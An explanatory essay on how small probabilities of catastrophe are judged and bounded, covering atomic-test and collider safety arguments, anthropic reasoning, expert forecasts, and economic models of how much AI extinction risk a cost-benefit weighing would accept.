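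Petra Kosonen has examined how someone might ignore small probabilities without running into Smith's asbestos problem. One method, "tail discounting", ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end. With a slice of 1 in 15,000, the homeowner would ignore part of the 1 in 10,000 chance of asbestos, but the remaining 1 in 30,000 would still count, however many kinds of asbestos were on the list. The method is clearly better for household risks, but it is less reassuring for a laboratory, because extinction is at the bad end of the ranking and would be among the first outcomes ignored.

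Kosonen also argues that people who ignore small probabilities are open to exploitation. Suppose someone ignores chances below 1 in 1,000 and would rather have a 1% chance of a vast fortune than £10. They hold a ticket with a 5% chance of turning into that 1% chance. They ignore the ticket's 1 in 2,000 chance of the fortune, so they would pay a penny to exchange it for a 5% chance of £10. If the 5% chance comes up, they would pay another penny to exchange the £10 for the 1% chance of the fortune. They have then paid two pence for a chance the original ticket would have given them free, and if it doesn't come up, they have wasted a penny. Like Samuelson's colleague, they could avoid this only by sticking to a plan.

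These puzzles arise only when prizes or losses can grow without limit. If only people alive today count, the loss from extinction is at most 8 billion lives. Avoiding a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of that loss is worth about a penny at HSE's value per life, so practical decisions can ignore it without needing a probability threshold. If 10¹⁷ future lives count, avoiding the same chance is worth £165,000. A 10⁻⁷ chance of extinction matters even if future lives don't count, since it amounts to 800 expected deaths among people alive today.

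## Can the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe be shown to be low enough?

A laboratory might accept a limit of 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻¹⁵ on the risk of extinction and still have no way to show that its experiment meets the limit. People assess ordinary hazards by looking at the accident record or running tests. Neither method works well for very small probabilities, even when a failure would destroy only one aircraft.

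### How much testing can prove

Suppose a device fails at random, at an average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is *e* raised to the power −λ*T*. After *T* hours with no failures, an engineer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate so high that this clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that remains is the one for which

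*e*^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / *T* ≈ 3/*T*

Three hundred hours without a failure therefore support a failure rate below about 1 in 100 per hour. Supporting the aviation limit of 1 in a billion per hour would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. The world's large jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, so the whole fleet would have to carry the same system for 38 years without a failure. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

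Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA engineers, examined the ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The usual one is to build a very reliable system from less reliable parts. If an aircraft has three flight computers and each fails once in 1,000 hours, about 3,000 hours of testing can support that failure rate for each computer. If they fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours.

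It is hard to show that the computers fail independently. Showing by testing that they fail together at most once in a billion hours would again take 3 billion hours. For hardware, engineers can give each computer its own power supply and wiring, and they know a good deal about how parts wear out. But three copies of a program contain the same mistakes, and even separately written programs can fail together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program, written by different students, on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

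Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could measure such low failure rates for software. Instead of measurements, aviation regulators require a strict process for writing and checking the software, with stricter requirements when an error would have worse consequences. The figure of 1 in a billion therefore depends on an argument about the design as well as on measurements. When the argument is wrong, accidents and near misses eventually reveal the mistake.

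### The first atomic test

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb faced a possible catastrophe that they could not test for. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Before the Trinity test in July 1945, physicists on the project satisfied themselves that this would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a report dated August 1946, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*.

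Like any fire, the reaction could spread only if the burning region produced energy faster than it lost it. The three physicists compared the energy fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. They found the losses would be larger at every temperature, even under assumptions that favoured the reaction.

Their report gives no probability of disaster. Kent finds the argument convincing but notes that they left open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way. They also called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

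Compton's limit of three in a million comes from an interview he gave to the novelist Pearl Buck, which *American Weekly* published in 1959. He reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded this figure, and that the calculated risk turned out to be slightly lower. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, where the number came from. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe considered the analysis definitive and thought it could not yield a meaningful probability.

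Compton apparently never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that it reflected a real opinion about how much risk was acceptable. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The three-in-a-million figure is weak evidence of the actual danger.

Bethe was right about the atmosphere, but weapons scientists sometimes made serious errors. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that the lithium-7 in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

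### What the Moon could show about the RHIC collider

The physicists who assessed the RHIC collider in 1999 had better evidence, because similar collisions had already occurred in nature. Public worry grew after the physicist Frank Wilczek discussed strangelets in *Scientific American* that July. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about attempts to stop the colliders, notes that Wilczek had called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

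Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, explained that a disaster would require four unlikely conditions. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, and the collider would have to be able to make such a lump. The lump would also need a negative electric charge, so that it would attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and keep growing. A positively charged lump would gather electrons and behave like an odd but harmless atom.

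The reviewers thought theory was enough to rule all this out, but they also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which include atomic nuclei travelling at almost the speed of light, constantly strike the Moon, whose surface contains iron and has no atmosphere to shield it. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, one should have consumed the Moon by now.

The revised version of the review turns this into numbers. Over 5 billion years, iron nuclei from space have hit iron on the Moon about 10²⁸ times. A strangelet made this way would be moving fast and might break apart in the lunar soil, so the reviewers counted only one collision in a million, leaving 10²². Let *p* be the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet. The expected number on the Moon is then 10²² × *p*. Since the Moon still exists, they took this number to be less than one, which makes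 *p* less than 10⁻²². RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so its total risk would be at most

2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻²² = 2 × 10⁻¹¹

This calculation assumes that iron is as good as gold at making strangelets, and that collisions at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator are as dangerous as RHIC's. The reviewers repeated it with collisions more like RHIC's, which are much rarer on the Moon:

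| Collisions on the Moon that count | Effective number | Bound on RHIC's ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Heavy nuclei such as gold on iron, lower energy | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Heavy nuclei such as gold on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 |

The last row comes closest to what RHIC does, but its bound of 1 rules nothing out. The weakest informative bound is 10⁻⁵, which allows up to 60,000 expected deaths in a population of 6 billion. Kent originally printed this bound as 2 × 10⁻⁵ and corrected the mistake in 2015.

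Kent's correction also points out that these bounds are less certain than they seem. If the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon had been one, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is poor evidence against a risk at the stated level. Under the 95% standard that engineers use to get 3/*T*, each bound should be about three times higher.

### What the supernovae could show

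In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) identified a more serious gap in the lunar argument. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris flies on at great speed. At RHIC, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest. If strangelets formed only at the centre of a collision, those on the Moon would all break apart, while those at RHIC might survive.

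To close this gap, the three physicists considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars and end up inside new stars. They calculated that the average star would contain 10¹⁶ × *p* strangelets. A strangelet would convert its star into strange matter and release enough energy to look like a supernova.

If *p* is the probability that a collision produces a dangerous strangelet, strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* stars a year in a typical galaxy of about 25 billion stars, averaged over 10 billion years. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. Even if strangelets caused half of these, they would destroy only 0.0025 stars a year, so *p* must be below 10⁻¹⁹. The risk from RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years is therefore below 2 × 10⁻⁸.

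Dar and colleagues got their mistaken figure of 500 million safe years by calculating how long RHIC could run, at this bound, before the expected number of dangerous strangelets reached one. By then, a disaster could already be more likely than not. They made the same mistake about a slower disaster, in which a strangelet would take up to billions of years to consume the planet. Their bound for that case was a hundred times weaker, so they called five million years of running safe.

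The Brookhaven reviewers made a similar mistake in their first version. They described the supernova bound as 100 million times below "the value required for the safety of RHIC", but at that value RHIC would produce about one dangerous strangelet every five years. They also wrote that the lunar results left a "comfortable margin of error", though Kent calculated that these results allowed up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. Kent suspects that the reviewers showed only that a disaster was not likely and overlooked the need to also exclude small probabilities.

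After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues removed these reassurances and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They also acknowledged a gap in the supernova argument. A strangelet might last long enough to start growing in a laboratory but decay in space long before it became part of a star. If strangelets also formed only at the centre of a collision, there would be "no entirely satisfactory totally empirical limit". Busza and colleagues thought both assumptions highly contrived and still considered the theoretical case for safety sufficient.

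The public heard much less about the revision. In October 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory announced in its *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* that there were "no credible mechanisms" for a catastrophe. According to Kent, the US government authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original review, and Brookhaven's website still linked to that version in April 2003.

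### A bound is not an estimate

A risk bound rules out probabilities above some figure but does not show how far below it the true probability is. A new driver who has gone 300 days without a crash can be 95% confident that the risk is below 1% a day. The actual risk is probably far lower, and the bound is this high only because 300 days is a short record. All the RHIC bounds are compatible with a risk of exactly zero, which is what Kent thinks current theory implies. Posner assumed a risk of 1 in 10 million, and the fact that this falls between two of the bounds does not make it more likely to be the real risk.

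Kent suggests that anyone who must rely on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if they knew that the risk was exactly that high. If they wouldn't, they need a tighter bound or a different argument. They can also combine a bound with theoretical reasons for thinking the danger unreal, but they can't simply multiply the two probabilities. The calculations about the Moon and the stars use some of the same theory, so a mistake in that theory could undermine both the bound and the theoretical reasons.

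### The Large Hadron Collider

The same questions arose about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine that CERN started up near Geneva in 2008. Dar and colleagues had already warned that their method would be much weaker there. The LHC's collisions between lead nuclei would have about thirty times the energy of RHIC's, and cosmic rays of that energy are rarer. The safety margin would shrink by a factor of about 53,000, raising the bound from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to about 1 in 1,000 for ten years. They suggested that the bound would improve by a factor of about 100 billion if iron were assumed to be as effective as lead, but that assumption again relies on theory.

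CERN published a new safety review by five physicists in June 2008. It noted that cosmic rays had already produced at least 100,000 times as many collisions on Earth as the LHC would, at the same energies or higher. The review also argued that strangelet production at the LHC looked even less likely than before, because RHIC's collisions had behaved as the standard models predicted.

Much of the debate now concerned microscopic black holes, which the LHC could make if some speculative theories with extra dimensions were right. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate almost instantly, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but nobody had observed this. The Earth's survival could not fully show that the LHC was safe, because an electrically neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the planet, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay inside it.

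Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who was one of the five reviewers, studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast neutral black holes. They calculated that any black hole able to consume the Earth before the Sun dies would have destroyed white dwarfs much sooner. Astronomers can see white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old, so such black holes apparently don't exist.

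According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, though Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Nobody can be certain enough of having made no mistake to justify a probability that low. If it were justified, the expected number of deaths would be far below a trillion-trillionth, and the experiment would meet every limit anyone has proposed.

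### The chance of an error in the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for such mistakes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. A report that calculates a tiny risk has calculated P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe *if* its argument is sound. The probability people need is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

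Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is now about 1 in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so it would still be about 1 in a million if the report's figure were 10⁻⁴⁰.

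The chance that a safety argument has a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical journals which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying, though most would not overturn a paper's conclusions. Physicists reviewing a collider have more time than a nurse, but it would be surprising if they were a million times more reliable.

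An argument can also fail when its arithmetic is correct. Ord and colleagues say that a sound argument needs an adequate theory, a model that represents the situation well enough, and correct calculations. If the chances of these are 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, there is about a 1.2% chance that at least one fails. The model is the most likely to fail in this example, and it was the part that failed at Castle Bravo, where the designers understood nuclear fusion but left an important reaction out of their model.

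If a calculation puts the risk at 1 in a billion, an unknown error could mean that the true risk is much higher, but at most 1 in a billion lower. When the calculated risk is moderate, an error is often just as likely to mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher.

The hardest number to choose is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make the activity dangerous. As Busza and colleagues observe, a batter hitting a fastball involves more total energy than a collision at RHIC, although the energy is far less concentrated. Even without a safety review, no sensible person would put the chance that the next hit destroys the world at 1 in 1,000. Similarly, a physicist who considered dangerous strangelets absurd before reading any review could choose a very small number, which would make the total risk small, but the formula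 can't show whether that confidence is justified.

The strictest limits would be hard to meet. If the safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, keeping the total risk below 10⁻¹⁵ would require the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument, P(X | not A), to be below 10⁻¹². The laboratory would need to be almost certain that its experiment was safe even without that argument.

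A second safety argument can reduce the risk from errors. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both are flawed is still 1 in 1,000, the risk from errors falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. As with the three flight computers, this result depends on independence, and two teams of physicists with the same training may overlook the same errors.

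### Why survival is weak evidence

We cannot answer these arguments simply by pointing to humanity's survival so far, because nobody could have recorded human extinction. Modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, so the 3/*T* rule would put the risk of extinction from long-standing natural causes below about 1 in 100,000 a year. But the rule assumes that the observer could have recorded a failure. If catastrophes destroyed 999 of a thousand planets with intelligent life, historians on the last planet would find no extinction in their past, just as they would if catastrophes never happened.

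Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, say that events missing from the record for this reason lie in an "anthropic shadow". Philosophers disagree about how much this matters because they disagree about whether people can treat their own existence as new evidence about the danger. Teruji Thomas argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow does not bias estimates of risk in the way many writers suppose. Survival was more likely if the danger was low, so learning that we survived can still be a reason to think it was low.

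Evidence from the Moon, distant supernovae and old white dwarfs largely avoids the problem, because people could still be here to notice if strangelets or black holes had destroyed them. People could not observe vacuum decay in this way. In this scenario, empty space is not in its most stable state, and a violent enough collision would start a change that destroyed everything it reached. The change would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it before it reached them.

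In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated how many cosmic-ray collisions had occurred close enough that any vacuum decay they caused would have reached Earth by now. With updated data, Busza and colleagues put the number at about 10⁴⁷ for iron nuclei at RHIC's energy, which leads to a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the risk from the collider. However, the evidence that none of these collisions caused vacuum decay is that people exist, and nobody would have been alive to observe the other outcome.

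Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a way around this in 2005, using the Earth's formation date. The Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago, when the universe was already about 9 billion years old. Many similar planets are much older. If catastrophes that sterilise whole regions of space were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because few places would last long enough to produce observers later.

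Suppose one planet forms 4 billion years before another, and each takes the same time to develop intelligent life. If such a catastrophe strikes every 100 million years on average, the later planet's chance of lasting the extra 4 billion years is *e*⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so observers on late planets would be extremely rare. If it strikes every 10 billion years on average, the chance is 67%, and it would not be surprising to find oneself on a late planet.

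Tegmark and Bostrom used the ages of planets to conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years. If nature produces the dangerous kind of collision at least a thousand times as often as a laboratory does, the laboratory's risk is below 10⁻¹² per year. This bound is much weaker than 2 × 10⁻²⁶, but it doesn't take human survival for granted. It relies on the assumption that people can reason as if they were typical observers, which some philosophers reject. It also doesn't apply to dangers that nature never produces, such as a new weapon or an engineered virus.

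### When only judgement is left

When a danger has no natural counterpart and no track record, people have to rely on expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is less unusual than it seems. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 also lacked large statistical trials. Refusing to use rough probabilities doesn't help when doing nothing is also a choice.

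The shuttle is also one of the few cases where later events tested such judgements. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers tended to give higher figures and managers the lowest. The 24 successful flights before the accident could show only that the risk was below about 12%. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

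Experts can disagree even more about dangers to the whole world. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of existential hazards. In one dispute over whether laboratory research on influenza could start a pandemic, two groups of scientists used the same simple model, which multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape and spread. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

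Beard and colleagues recommend more structured methods, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own. This can keep the most senior person from dominating the discussion, but it can't supply evidence that none of the experts has.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades, and found that events they had called impossible happened about 15% of the time. Weather forecasters do much better, partly because they find out every day whether they were right. Nobody who forecasts extinction will get that feedback. Even for lesser disasters, checking whether "1 in a million" forecasts were accurate would take millions of forecasts.

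In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists in particular risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the groups' estimates. When the institute later checked predictions that had come due, the two groups were about equally accurate, so their records gave little reason to prefer either group's view of extinction.

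The wording of a question can also affect the answers. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on the phrasing, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

Estimates this uncertain can still show that a risk exceeds a strict limit. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, some 5,000 times the highest limit that Russell proposed for AI. The risk would be acceptable by Russell's standard only if their estimate were too high by more than that factor. Showing that a risk is below such a limit is much harder, because an expert who says "1 in 100 million" is claiming a precision that no forecaster has demonstrated.

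## How much extinction risk would a weighing of costs and benefits accept?

Expert estimates of the extinction risk from AI are far above the fixed limits that Russell and others have proposed, but those limits don't depend on what people might gain. If advanced AI made everyone much richer or cured most diseases, people might reasonably accept a risk that no regulator would allow for a chemical plant. Several economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how large that risk could be.

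The best-known calculation is by Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth. According to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, the calculation began as back-of-the-envelope sums, and the result surprised him. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) presents two models, one in which the danger continues for as long as people use the AI and another in which they run a single risk when they adopt it.

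### When to stop using a dangerous source of growth

Suppose AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but has a 1% chance each year of causing human extinction. A planner decides how many years, *T*, to use it. After that, both the growth and the danger stop. Jones made up the 1% for illustration and chose 10% to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

Let *g* be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and *u*(*c*) the utility of consuming *c*. Consumption grows from *c*₀ to *c*₀*e*^(*gT*), and humanity survives with probability *e*^(−δ*T*). Extinction has a utility of zero. The planner therefore chooses *T* to maximise

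*e*^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀*e*^(*gT*))

Using the AI a little longer brings more consumption but puts everything at risk again. Per year of use, the expected loss is δ × *u*(*c*). The gain is the extra consumption, *g* × *c*, multiplied by the utility of one more unit, *u*′(*c*). The planner should stop when the two are equal:

δ × *u*(*c*) = *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), so *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/δ

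The left side of the second equation is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The right side is 10%/1%, or 10. Population size doesn't appear because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally.

Jones starts by valuing the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is now worth about six times annual consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, and the planner uses the AI until the ratio reaches 10.

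With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If today's consumption is 1, then *u*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*, and the value of a year of life is also 6 + ln *c*. The planner stops when

6 + ln *c* = 10, so *c* = *e*⁴ ≈ 55

At 10% growth, consumption takes 40 years to rise 55-fold. The total risk of extinction over that time is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or about 33%.

The planner gains little from such a dangerous gamble. Expected utility rises from 6 to 0.67 × 10 = 6.7, about as much as if consumption doubled for certain. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would double consumption in 35 years and multiply it by 55 in 200 years, but the model leaves this growth out, so a planner who refuses the AI keeps today's living standards forever.

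The answer is also very sensitive to the yearly risk. At 2% a year, *g*/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so the planner never uses the AI. At 1.5%, the planner uses it for less than seven years and accepts a total risk of about 10%. At 0.5%, the planner uses it for 140 years and accepts a total risk of 50%. Making the technology safer can increase the total risk because the planner uses it for longer.

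### Why curvature lowers the accepted risk

Economists use a number called γ to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility has a γ of 1. With a γ of 2, Jones's utility function becomes

*u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*

Today's utility is still 6. Doubling consumption adds 0.5, doubling it again adds only 0.25, and no amount of wealth can raise utility above 7. The value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. The planner stops at that point, after 4.5 years, with a total risk of about 4%. With a γ of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a risk of about 2%. With a γ of 5, the same method gives a risk of about 1%.

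In Jones's other model, the danger comes all at once. Adopting AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone immediately. The planner adds up utility over all future years, giving later years less weight. With Jones's settings for births, deaths and impatience, the weight falls by 2% a year. For a γ of 2, the totals are

without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325

with AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 ≈ 341.7

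The first term is what the future would be worth if utility were always at its maximum of 7. The second subtracts the shortfall from that maximum, which shrinks faster when consumption grows faster. The planner adopts AI if the chance of success multiplied by 341.7 exceeds 325, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even infinite consumption from the first day would only eliminate the shortfall, raising the total to 350 and the highest acceptable risk to 7.1%.

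Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more. Suppose AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The total with AI becomes 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or about 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Extra consumption is worth less and less as people get richer, but an extra year of life gives them another year of everything they enjoy. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk.

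| Curvature (γ) | Total risk accepted when AI carries 1% a year | Highest one-time risk, faster growth only | Highest one-time risk, faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 for one-time risks) | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The figures in the second and third columns are similar partly by coincidence, because the second column depends on the assumed yearly risk of 1%. With 8 billion people alive, even the lowest figure in the table, 1.9%, means about 150 million expected deaths.

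### Paying to make AI safer

A planner might be able to reduce the risk instead of accepting or refusing it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes people will develop AI anyway and asks how much they should spend on safety. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than yearly US output per person, about $85,000.

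In the main example, AI has a 1% chance of ending humanity after ten years. Safety work can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's output on it would eliminate a quarter. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of its output every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best share of output to spend averaged 8.1%, and it was zero in a third of them. These results count only people alive today. Adding one future generation of the same size raises the 15.8% figure to 29.5%.

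The main figure is hard to reconcile with the assumptions behind it. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but reducing a person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The draft of March 2025 appears to count only one year's cost for the ten years of spending. With the full cost included, the best amount to spend on safety in the main example would be zero unless the spending worked more than twice as well as Jones assumed.

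The case for spending is stronger if cheap precautions are available. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2025) propose US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, including better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens and AI safety research. They estimate that together these measures would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would make them more than thirty times as effective per dollar as the safety spending in Jones's main example.

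In a US population of 330 million, a reduction of that size would save about 181,500 lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and assume that the benefit arrives after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. The measures therefore pass an ordinary cost-benefit test without counting benefits to future generations.

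The least well supported number is the reduction of 0.1 points, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. On these assumptions, the measures are worth $400 billion only if they reduce the risk by at least about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate, and their other choices are deliberately cautious.

### Waiting for a safer launch

Jones's cutoffs show when using AI is better than never using it, but he notes that it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further, and only then compare costs and benefits. He also cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that irreversible costs can justify adopting a transformative technology more slowly.

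Nick Bostrom calculates how long to wait if only people alive today count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building AI that far surpasses humans to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and the average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligent AI could give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. An immediate launch with a risk *x* of killing everyone would then increase life expectancy as long as

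(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This allows any risk up to 97%. If successful AI extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

These limits compare launching now with never launching. Suppose instead that the launch can be delayed, and that safety research reduces the launch risk, initially 50%, by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points. A person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but this matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss from waiting is about 2.5% × 50%, or 1.25 percentage points, and waiting is clearly better. As the risk falls, each year of research removes less of it, and someone who dies waiting is more likely to have missed a successful launch. In Bostrom's formula, the gain and loss from waiting become equal after 9.4 years, when the launch risk is still about 19%.

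The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how the best delay changes with the assumptions. If the risk starts at 20% and falls at the same rate, the best delay is only eight months, and if it starts at 5%, it is best not to delay at all. If the risk starts at 50% and research halves it every year, the best delay is 3.9 years, by which time the risk is about 3%. Valuing later years of life less, at a discount rate of 3%, lengthens the 9.4-year delay to 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay falls to 6.7 years.

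Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once developers have a finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret programmes or become permanent, and he does not endorse any particular policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

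The best delay is much longer for someone who cares about humanity's survival rather than their own. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the launch risk against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Suppose those dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and the launch risk again starts at 50% and falls by a tenth annually. Waiting about 38 years, until the launch risk is below 1%, would maximise humanity's chance of survival. Binder found that risks of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, and worried that selfish developers would accept more.

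Faster growth could also reduce danger if it helped humanity pass quickly through a risky period. Jones attributes this argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) added ordinary growth and the benefits of pausing to Jones's model. According to a correction in August 2025, the published pause results contained an error, and the corrected calculations favoured a pause in some cases.

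### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Curvature makes a planner cautious by reducing the value of extra wealth, but people can be cautious even when every gain is worth the same to them. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species as much as the last. She can visit one nature reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and otherwise will see none. The second has a higher expected utility, 50 against 49, yet choosing the first seems reasonable.

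Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows this choice. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If the weight is the probability *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use *p*² instead. A 50% chance then gets a weight of 25%, so the second reserve is worth only 25 species to Sheila.

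The same method can be applied to extinction. Suppose that the status quo has a utility of 0.9, successful AI has a utility of 1 and extinction has a utility of 0. With an extinction risk of *x*, ordinary expected utility favours AI if

1 − *x* > 0.9, so *x* < 10%

With a weight of *p*², the condition is

(1 − *x*)² > 0.9, so *x* < 5.1%

This weighting roughly halves the acceptable risk. It would likewise reduce Jones's one-time cutoff of 4.9% to about 2.5%.

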